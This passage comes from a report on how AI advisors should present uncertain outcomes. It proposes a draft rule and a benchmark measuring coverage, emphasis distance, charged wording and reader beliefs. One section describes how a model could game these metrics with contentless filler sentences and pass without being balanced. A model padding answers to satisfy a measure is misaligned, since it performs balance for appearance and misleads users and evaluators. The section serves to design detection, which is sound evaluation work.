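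The shares also depend on what counts as zero. Suppose the person compares the business with keeping their job, which is worth 20 points, the same as a small profit. The five values become +80, 0, −20, −40 and −120. Breaking even now gets 7.7% of the attention and the small profit gets none. An advisor could therefore change which outcome gets no attention just by choosing a different comparison.

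Another option is to give more attention to outcomes that affect the decision. These could be identified by leaving out each outcome in turn and seeing whether the best choice changes. Suppose the job is worth only 3 points. The business is worth 0 points on average, so the person should keep the job. If the advisor leaves out failure and the person treats the other four outcomes as equally likely, the average rises to 25 and starting the business looks better. Leaving out the small loss raises the average to 5, which also changes the choice. Leaving out any other outcome does not change it.

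The small loss is a fifth the size of failure and would be easy to skip, but a person who never hears about it makes the wrong choice. Breaking even is irrelevant under the test because leaving it out keeps the average at zero. But it matters a great deal for other decisions the person may have to make, such as whether to keep the shop open after two years without a profit.

Of the three principles, relevance is probably the closest to what a good human advisor does, but it is the hardest to check because it depends on the person's alternatives and plans. An advisor can always justify discouraging someone by claiming that failure is the relevant outcome.

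The principles work best together. The advisor should use probability to decide which outcomes to include and how much space to give each by default. Relevance can then justify extra detail, if the advisor explains why. Stakes should matter mainly when the person could not recover from an outcome.

### Extra space for ruinous harm

An average over one year understates a harm that someone can't recover from, because the risk builds up over time and the harm ends their later chances. Suppose a business has a 2% chance of bankrupting its owner each year. The chance of bankruptcy within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An owner who goes bankrupt in the third year also misses whatever the business would have earned in the remaining seven.

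Errors in the estimate also matter more when the possible loss is severe. If the real chance of a small loss is 5% instead of 2%, the person loses a little more often than expected and can adjust, but if the same error concerns the loss of their home, they may find out only when it is too late. A few extra words can also prevent some harms altogether. For example, if the danger comes from a personal guarantee on a loan, the advisor can suggest looking for a loan without one.

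An advisor can state a low probability plainly and still explain how the risk builds up ("about 2% a year, or 18% over ten years") and how uncertain the estimate is ("between 2% and 5% a year"). Neither requires describing the day the bank takes the house. People may already give a 2% chance too much weight when they choose, and a vivid description would increase that weight.

This reply is mostly convincing, but a plain number can fail as well, because someone skimming a long answer may miss a 2% chance of ruin in the middle of a list. The advisor can give the risk its own sentence near the beginning and use any extra space to explain how to prevent or limit the harm, which is the part the person can act on.

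The exception should also apply to harm from doing nothing. A treatment may work only in the early stages of a disease, or a job offer may expire, so waiting can be the choice that a person can't undo. If an advisor gives extra space only to the dangers of acting, it will favor the status quo. Whether an outcome is ruinous also depends on the person. Losing $20,000 would annoy one investor and ruin another, so an advisor may have to ask about someone's savings to determine whether the exception applies.

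### A draft rule

The following draft is an illustration. No developer or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

A rule for AI advisors could apply whenever someone asks whether to make a choice with uncertain results. The advisor would name the main ways the choice could turn out for that person, good and bad. It would also say whether they could end up about where they are now, and what would probably happen if they did not act. It would merge similar outcomes instead of leaving them out. If there is evidence for a probability, the advisor would give it as a number and state the time period. It would label its own estimates and give a range for them, and if it had no basis for a number, it would say so. It would give equally likely outcomes about the same amount of detail and describe gains and losses in equally plain words. It could say more about an outcome that would ruin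 the person or that they could not undo, including one that results from waiting. In that case it would state the probability if it could, explain why the outcome deserves extra attention, and use the extra words to help the person prevent or limit it. In an emergency, it would begin with what the person should do now and leave everything else until later. In a brief answer, it would cover the whole range of outcomes in a sentence or two and offer more detail. If the person asked about only one outcome, it would answer that question and mention the others briefly.

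The first point applies only when someone asks whether to do something. A person who asks how to register a company has probably already decided, and a list of possible outcomes would be a nuisance. The words "for them" are meant to stop an advisor from giving failure too much weight by listing its effects, such as lost savings and unpaid debts, as separate outcomes.

A rule that covers both the present situation and not acting separates the two meanings of "nothing happened". There are similar standards for how patient decision aids describe the options, but an AI advisor has to apply them to choices that have no prepared leaflet.

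The second point is the hardest to follow because an advisor that must produce numbers may invent them. Even a guess that looks neutral can mislead. Giving each of five outcomes a 20% chance, for example, puts a combined 40% chance on the two extremes, wealth and ruin. If the advisor has no evidence for that, it would do better to say, "I can't give you reliable odds, but a modest gain or loss seems more likely than either extreme." The EU's "conservative best estimate" would be a poor substitute, because a deliberately low estimate distorts the odds even if the advisor means well.

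The rule deliberately requires only about the same detail for each outcome, since some outcomes take longer to explain than others. Two reviewers may therefore disagree about whether an answer complies, which makes compliance harder to test.

The fourth point has a loophole, since an overcautious advisor could call every bad outcome ruinous. Requiring the advisor to give the probability and a practical step makes this harder. An advisor that writes "there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of this" has at least shown the reader how small the danger is. If the advisor can't think of anything the reader could do, it has little reason to keep writing about the harm.

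People may also find the answers too long or too cold. Someone who is frightened or excited might want sympathy before a list of probabilities. The draft allows this, as long as the sympathy doesn't replace the probabilities.

### Before and after

Suppose someone with $30,000 in savings asks whether to leave their job and open a bicycle repair shop. The advisor has data on similar shops, and the odds are the same as in the earlier example. It might write:

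> Opening your own shop is a big step, and many founders put everything into a business that fails. You could use up your savings, fall behind on the rent and spend years getting your career back on track. If it works, though, you could earn far more than you do now and be your own boss. I'd think hard before deciding.

This answer spends 31 words on failure and 17 on success, and none on the three outcomes in between. "Pour everything into an idea" and "burn through your savings" are more dramatic than they need to be. The only advice is to think hard, and the person still doesn't know what keeping the job would mean for their savings. Under the draft rule, the advisor could write:

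> Based on similar shops, five outcomes each have about a 20% chance over the first two years: the shop thrives and pays you several times your salary, it makes a small profit, you break even and still have your $30,000, you lose a few thousand dollars, or the shop fails and costs you all your savings. Losing all your savings could take years to recover from, so I suggest deciding now how much you will spend before closing. If you keep your job, you will probably save about $10,000 over the same two years.

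The new answer is nearly twice as long, and failure still gets the most words, but the extra sentence about failure explains why it matters and gives the person a way to limit the loss. The answer also doesn't tell them what to choose. Someone who hates their job might reasonably accept these odds, while someone with children to support might not.

If the person asked only, "What's the worst that could happen?", a brief answer would be enough:

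> You have about a 20% chance of losing all $30,000, but about a 60% chance of ending up fairly close to where you are now.

In an emergency, the advisor should begin with what to do, not with a list of outcomes. If someone describes sudden crushing chest pain, the answer should start with "Call an ambulance now." The advisor can add that the cause may turn out to be less serious, as long as this doesn't delay the call.

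## How could balance be measured?

A developer that adopted a rule like the one drafted in the previous section would need to know how often its models follow it. No published test appears to compare the space an AI answer gives each outcome, including no change, with that outcome's probability. Some existing tests measure part of this. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured how much of an answer went to each political argument, but arguments have no probabilities to compare this with. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI summaries fairly represent documents that disagree, such as good and bad reviews of a product.

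In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring balance. They measured whether a short text conveys all the answers a model might give to a question and how likely each one is. But their questions had factual answers, and none were about what might happen to someone who leaves a job.

A test of balance could combine these methods. The design that follows is a proposal, and nobody has run it.

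### Scenarios with known odds

The test can state the odds in the question to separate how a model presents outcomes from how it forecasts them. Models in OptimismBench repeated any odds they were given, so a lopsided answer to such a question probably comes from the presentation, not the forecast.

Suppose a user asks whether to open a bicycle repair shop and lists five results. Each happened to 20 of 100 similar shops in their first year.

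| Result | Effect on savings | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| A fire damages the shop | −$10,000 after insurance | Vivid |
| The rent goes up | −$10,000 | Ordinary |
| Nothing much changes | $0 | Ordinary |
| Regular customers spend more | +$10,000 | Ordinary |
| A famous cyclist praises the shop | +$10,000 | Vivid |

The two losses are equally large and equally likely, and so are the two gains. Suppose a model gives 35% of its text to the fire, 25% to the famous cyclist, 15% to the rent, 10% to the regular customers and 15% to no change. The two vivid events, the fire and the cyclist, get 60% and the ordinary gain and loss get 25%, a gap of 35 points. Losses get 50% and gains get 35%, a gap of 15 points. This model writes more about losses than gains, but its preference for vivid events over ordinary ones is stronger. If the only loss in the scenario were a disaster, nobody could tell these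 two tendencies apart.

A fire may get more text because it is more vivid than a famous customer, so a second version should reverse the financial effect of each event. In this version, the fire is at a competitor, whose customers bring the shop $10,000, and the cyclist's complaint costs the shop $10,000. The rent falls, and regular customers spend less. If the fire still gets the most text, the model is probably responding to its vividness rather than to the loss. Models may also write more about whatever comes first, so the test should use five rotations of the list, which put each result in every position once.

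The test also needs uneven odds, including very small ones. A model that always gave every outcome the same space would do perfectly in this equal-odds scenario, but it would create false balance if the fire had a 2% chance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues kept the odds between 20% and 80% in their test of gain and loss wording because they wanted to avoid near-certainties.

Their attempt at neutral wording gave the chance of a positive outcome without hopeful language. It still mentioned only the good result, so they treated comparisons with that wording as secondary. It is hard to be neutral with one number, and listing every outcome with its odds avoids this problem.

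The scenarios should come from several fields. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) used 230 scenarios from nine fields, including health, money, careers, law and housing, to test whether sympathy crowds out practical help. Ten scenarios in each of nine fields, with two versions, five orders and five repeats of every question, would produce 4,500 answers per model.

Some questions should not get a list of outcomes. Ariel and Laban included 35 scenarios in which the user needed only sympathy, and one model gave unwanted practical advice in 41.9% of them. A balance test could also include emergencies, such as crushing chest pain, and simple requests, such as how to register a company. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score even if it listed outcomes when it shouldn't.

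### Which outcomes appear, and how much space they get

Four measures would cover most problems with the answers: which outcomes they mention, how much the emphasis on each outcome differs from its likelihood, how charged the wording is, and what readers believe afterward.

Coverage is the total probability of the outcomes an answer mentions. If five outcomes each have a 20% chance and an answer mentions only two of them, wealth and ruin, its coverage is 40%. Adding probabilities works better than counting outcomes because an advisor can't raise its score by listing failure as two outcomes, lost savings and unpaid debts.

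Medical researchers already check for some kinds of omission. Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, had two urologists score five chatbots with DISCERN, a 16-item checklist for information about treatments. The median score was 56.5 on a scale from 16 to 80. The chatbots did well at mentioning several treatment options but worse at discussing uncertainty and describing what happens without treatment. That last item doesn't cover whether an answer mentions that a treatment may make no difference, so a coverage test should check for both.

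The second measure, emphasis distance, compares each outcome's share of the text about outcomes, e, with its probability, p:

D = ½ × Σ|e − p|

The symbol Σ means adding up the differences for all outcomes, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. Suppose that in an answer about the business with five equally likely outcomes, 45% of this text covers ruin, 35% covers success and 20% covers the three outcomes in between.

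| Outcome | Share of text | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
| Success | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Three middle outcomes together | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, and half of that gives D = 0.40. This means 40% of the text would have to move to other outcomes to match the odds. The formula halves the total because it counts each misplaced word twice, once for the outcome with too many words and once for the outcome with too few.

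If the whole 20% were about breaking even and the answer never mentioned a small profit or a small loss, D would still be 0.40, but coverage would fall from 100% to 60%. The test therefore needs both measures.

D also doesn't show which way an answer leans. The lopsided answer about the bicycle shop in the previous section has a D of 0.60, and so would an answer with its word counts for failure and success swapped. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with summaries of reviews. A system that always exaggerates the bad reviews could get the same average fairness score as one that exaggerates the bad ones half the time and the good ones the other half. They solve this by averaging the differences for each kind of review with the plus and minus signs kept. For outcomes, that means averaging e − p over many answers. In the table, this difference is +25 points for ruin, +15 for success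 and −40 for the middle outcomes.

### How low should the distance be?

A score of zero is not a sensible target. The short answer near the beginning that merged the middle outcomes ("a three in five chance that your savings end up near where they are now") gives all the odds correctly, yet its D is 0.15. It used 17 of its 38 words for the middle outcomes, 9 for success and 12 for ruin. Li and colleagues make the same objection to measuring fairness by space alone, because a summary can represent many documents at once with a word such as "most".

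The exception for ruinous harm raises the score too. The improved answer about the bicycle shop, which used extra words to explain how to limit a loss, has a D of 0.32. If the advice on when to close the shop doesn't count as text about failure, D falls to 0.20. Researchers should decide on such rules before they see any answers.

They also need a rule for sentences that cover several outcomes. Li and colleagues used a language model to split compound sentences into simple ones, then another model to estimate which documents supported each one. A balance test could match simple sentences to outcomes in the same way, with people checking a sample.

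To set a reasonable target, the researchers could ask financial advisors, doctors and other professionals to write good answers to the same questions. If most of those answers score between 0.10 and 0.30, a score of 0.25 for a model would be normal, but an average of 0.50 would be worth investigating.

### Charged wording

Word counts don't measure tone, so a third measure is needed. For example, "a fire damages the shop" and "a fire guts your dream" have the same number of words, but the second is more alarming. Raters could compare the model's sentence about an outcome with the facts and mark whether the wording is stronger than the facts require. If they mark 30% of the sentences about losses and 10% of those about equal gains, the difference is 20 percentage points toward alarm. The test should report both percentages, because a model that exaggerates losses and gains equally would have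 a difference of zero.

This work is hard to automate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used three AI judges to decide whether answers on political topics were for, against or neutral. Pairs of judges agreed on the category only 61% to 72% of the time. Alarmism differs from political slant, but both depend on tone, so human raters seem worth the expense here.

### What readers believe afterward

The most direct measure would be to ask people who have read an answer to divide 100 points among the five outcomes according to how likely they think each one is. D can then be calculated with the same formula, using the reader's belief b in place of e. A reader who concludes from the answer about wealth and ruin that each has a 50% chance is 0.60 away from the true odds.

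The researchers should calculate this distance for each reader before averaging. Suppose a loss has a 30% chance and the advisor calls it "possible." If half the readers take that to mean 10% and half take it to mean 50%, their average estimate is the correct 30%, even though each reader is off by 20 percentage points.

A control group should read only the list of odds, because people may misjudge small chances even without slanted text. The difference between this group and the one that reads the AI's answer is the effect of the answer.

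Judging text by its readers' forecasts has a short history in AI. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. When readers put a 70% chance on a claim, it should be true about 70% of the time. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two stages:

- First, they had the model answer the same question many times. Another model summarized the answers, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.
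- Next, they rewarded Llama according to the forecast of a simulated reader. If the reader gave the correct answer a probability f, the reward was log f. A reader who gave it 60% earned the model −0.51, and one who gave it 5% earned −3.00. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when readers end up with accurate probabilities.

On trivia questions, people who read the retrained model's text made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from versions trained only to be correct. Accuracy was about the same or better.

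The experiment tested confidence in claims, which is different from the probability of an event. For example, an advisor can be certain that one shop in five fails. The log score would also be a poor choice for a test of advice, because it is infinitely bad when a reader gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens. Band and colleagues avoided the log score in their own evaluation for this reason. A reader who has never heard about breaking even might give it zero probability.

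They also point out a flaw in measuring calibration alone. A model that always expressed the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, would look perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help readers judge any particular claim. Varying the odds between scenarios avoids this, because readers' beliefs then have to change with the odds.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) take more account of differences between readers by representing the confidence a sentence conveys as a range of readings instead of one number. Their score penalizes a misleading sentence more heavily if readers agree on the wrong interpretation. They also built a system that rewrites answers to convey confidence more accurately, which reduced calibration error by up to 58%. Like Band and colleagues, they tested whether claims were true and did not examine what might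 follow from a choice.

### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Reading thousands of answers would take many people, so researchers often use language models instead. In Band and colleagues' trivia test, simulated and human readers gave closely matching results. Such agreement is unsurprising when an answer states a percentage, since the reader only has to find it.

Words are a bigger problem for simulated readers than numbers. Petridis and colleagues found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to many expressions, especially "possible." *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes another difference between models and people, reported in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026). When both rated how likely one event was to follow from another, the models rarely chose values near the middle of the scale and leaned toward the ends. A simulated reader might therefore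 treat a vague answer as nearly certain when a person would remain unsure. It seems safest to use simulated readers for answers with numbers and people for answers without them.

Kirchhof and colleagues found a way to test a summary with a model without asking the model to rate it. They collected 50 answers to a question, removed one word from another answer and had a model guess the missing word. It guessed once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading a short summary of them. If the summary conveys the same information, the two guesses should match. A test of advice could instead use 50 brief accounts of similar shops, ten for each result, with the advisor's answer as the summary. If that answer left out breaking even, the missing words in those ten accounts would be harder to guess.

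In 94.2% of cases, their method preferred a complete summary to one that left out some possibilities. A model that only rated how well each summary matched the answers did so in 47.9% of cases, though it was right 99.0% of the time when a summary contained altered facts. This judge was a small model, and a current one might do better. But it often missed omissions, which are the fault that matters here, so a judge should get a separate question about each outcome instead of a general question about balance.

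An answer can change more than people's beliefs. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with an AI more often when it showed uncertainty for individual words. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer did not increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. A reader test should therefore also include questions about what people would do next and whether they would look for more information.

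### Grading answers against a written rule

A developer could skip the measurements and ask an AI judge whether an answer follows the rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. GPT-4.1 wrote questions to test each rule, sixteen models answered them, and AI judges decided whether each answer complied.

Under one of OpenAI's rules, models should be "rationally optimistic." In the paper's example, a student who has failed an exam wants encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it by giving more balanced encouragement. Checking answers against this rule comes close to testing for symmetric communication, because an answer is penalized for exaggerating a good outcome. But an answer could be realistic about passing and failing without mentioning that the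 student might retake the exam and get about the same mark.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in 84% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's in 64%. For GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's rules, the paper gives 79% in one place and 74% in another. The researchers chose questions that would draw both good and bad answers from GPT-4.1, so these percentages don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

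The judges sometimes applied a rule too literally. One user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool and asked how to perform CPR while waiting for an ambulance. Three models gave instructions, and every judge marked their answers as breaking OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, which called for generic advice and a disclaimer. A judge with a rule about balanced outcomes could fail an answer that starts with "Call an ambulance now," unless the rule clearly exempts emergencies.

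Ahmed and colleagues also had three people judge 60 answers. To compare raters, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three pairs of people scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. On average, the AI judges agreed with each person at least as well as the other people did, but this is a very weak test because the people agreed so little with each other.

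Kappa is low partly because most answers complied. If two raters each approve 95% of answers, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16. A balance test can reduce this problem by including enough bad answers.

Other studies found anything from moderate to excellent agreement:

- Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three leading models judge compliance with OpenAI's rules. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the rules.
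- In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), GPT-4.1 and the researchers judged answers against about 20 requirements per scenario. Their kappa was 0.86, though the researchers presumably knew the requirements better than most raters would.
- In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI judges and people checked software designs against specific criteria. An AI judge agreed with a person 89.9% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 89.6% of the time.

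Specific questions seem to work better than broad principles. "Does the answer say that the shop could break even?" and "Does it give a probability for failure?" should produce more reliable grades than "Is this answer balanced?" The vaguest part of the draft rule, the requirement for about the same amount of detail, is better left to D.

AI judges need testing too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sets out checks such as reordering the answers, looking for a preference for longer ones, and testing whether different judges make the same mistakes. If they do, adding more judges helps little. In SpecEval, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favored their own answers, so the judges should come from several developers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that a judge's scores varied between runs even with settings meant to remove randomness.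 Researchers should therefore repeat the grading as well as the questions.

### How a model could pass without being balanced

The easiest way to improve a coverage score is to add a sentence with little substance. Suppose an answer has 55 words on ruin and 45 on success, then adds, "You might also end up about where you are now." If the judge accepts that sentence as covering all three middle outcomes, coverage rises from 40% to 100%. But the sentence is only 10 of 110 words, so D falls only from 0.60 to 0.51.

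A model could defeat D as well by adding 150 words of filler about how life often goes on much as before. The three middle outcomes would then have 60% of the text, which could bring D close to zero. Ariel and Laban's "deletion test" could be adapted to catch this. Their raters imagine removing every sentence that offers only sympathy and judge whether a useful answer remains. For outcomes, raters could remove every sentence that gives no probability, no concrete result and nothing the person could use to plan, then recalculate coverage and D. This would remove the filler but keep sentences such as "You could break even and still have your $30,000."

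People should probably do this part, at least until AI judges improve. In Ariel and Laban's study, two independent human raters agreed well on how badly sympathy had displaced useful content (weighted kappa of 0.79), but the human raters and two AI judges agreed much less (0.49).

Imbalance in the order of outcomes is harder to detect by counting, because an answer can give every outcome its correct share and still open with a bad one, such as a fire. Researchers could show some readers the original answer and others the same sentences in a different order. If the two groups then hold different beliefs, the order matters, and neither coverage nor D would have detected that effect.

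The hardest problem is that real users seldom know the odds. Coverage and charged wording can still be measured if experts agree on the main outcomes, although coverage then has to count outcomes instead of adding up their probabilities. D can sometimes be used with a range of probabilities. If the chance of ruin is between 5% and 20% and an answer devotes 45% of its text to ruin, that share is at least 25 percentage points higher than the probability. The extra space may still be justified, for example if it explains how to avoid the loss.

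Researchers could also ask the model for its probabilities in a separate conversation and compare them with what readers believe after reading its advice. If the model gives ruin a 10% chance and readers come away thinking the chance is 40%, the advice has failed to convey the model's estimate. Forecasting scores such as the CRPS can assess whether 10% was a good estimate, but only once the results are known.
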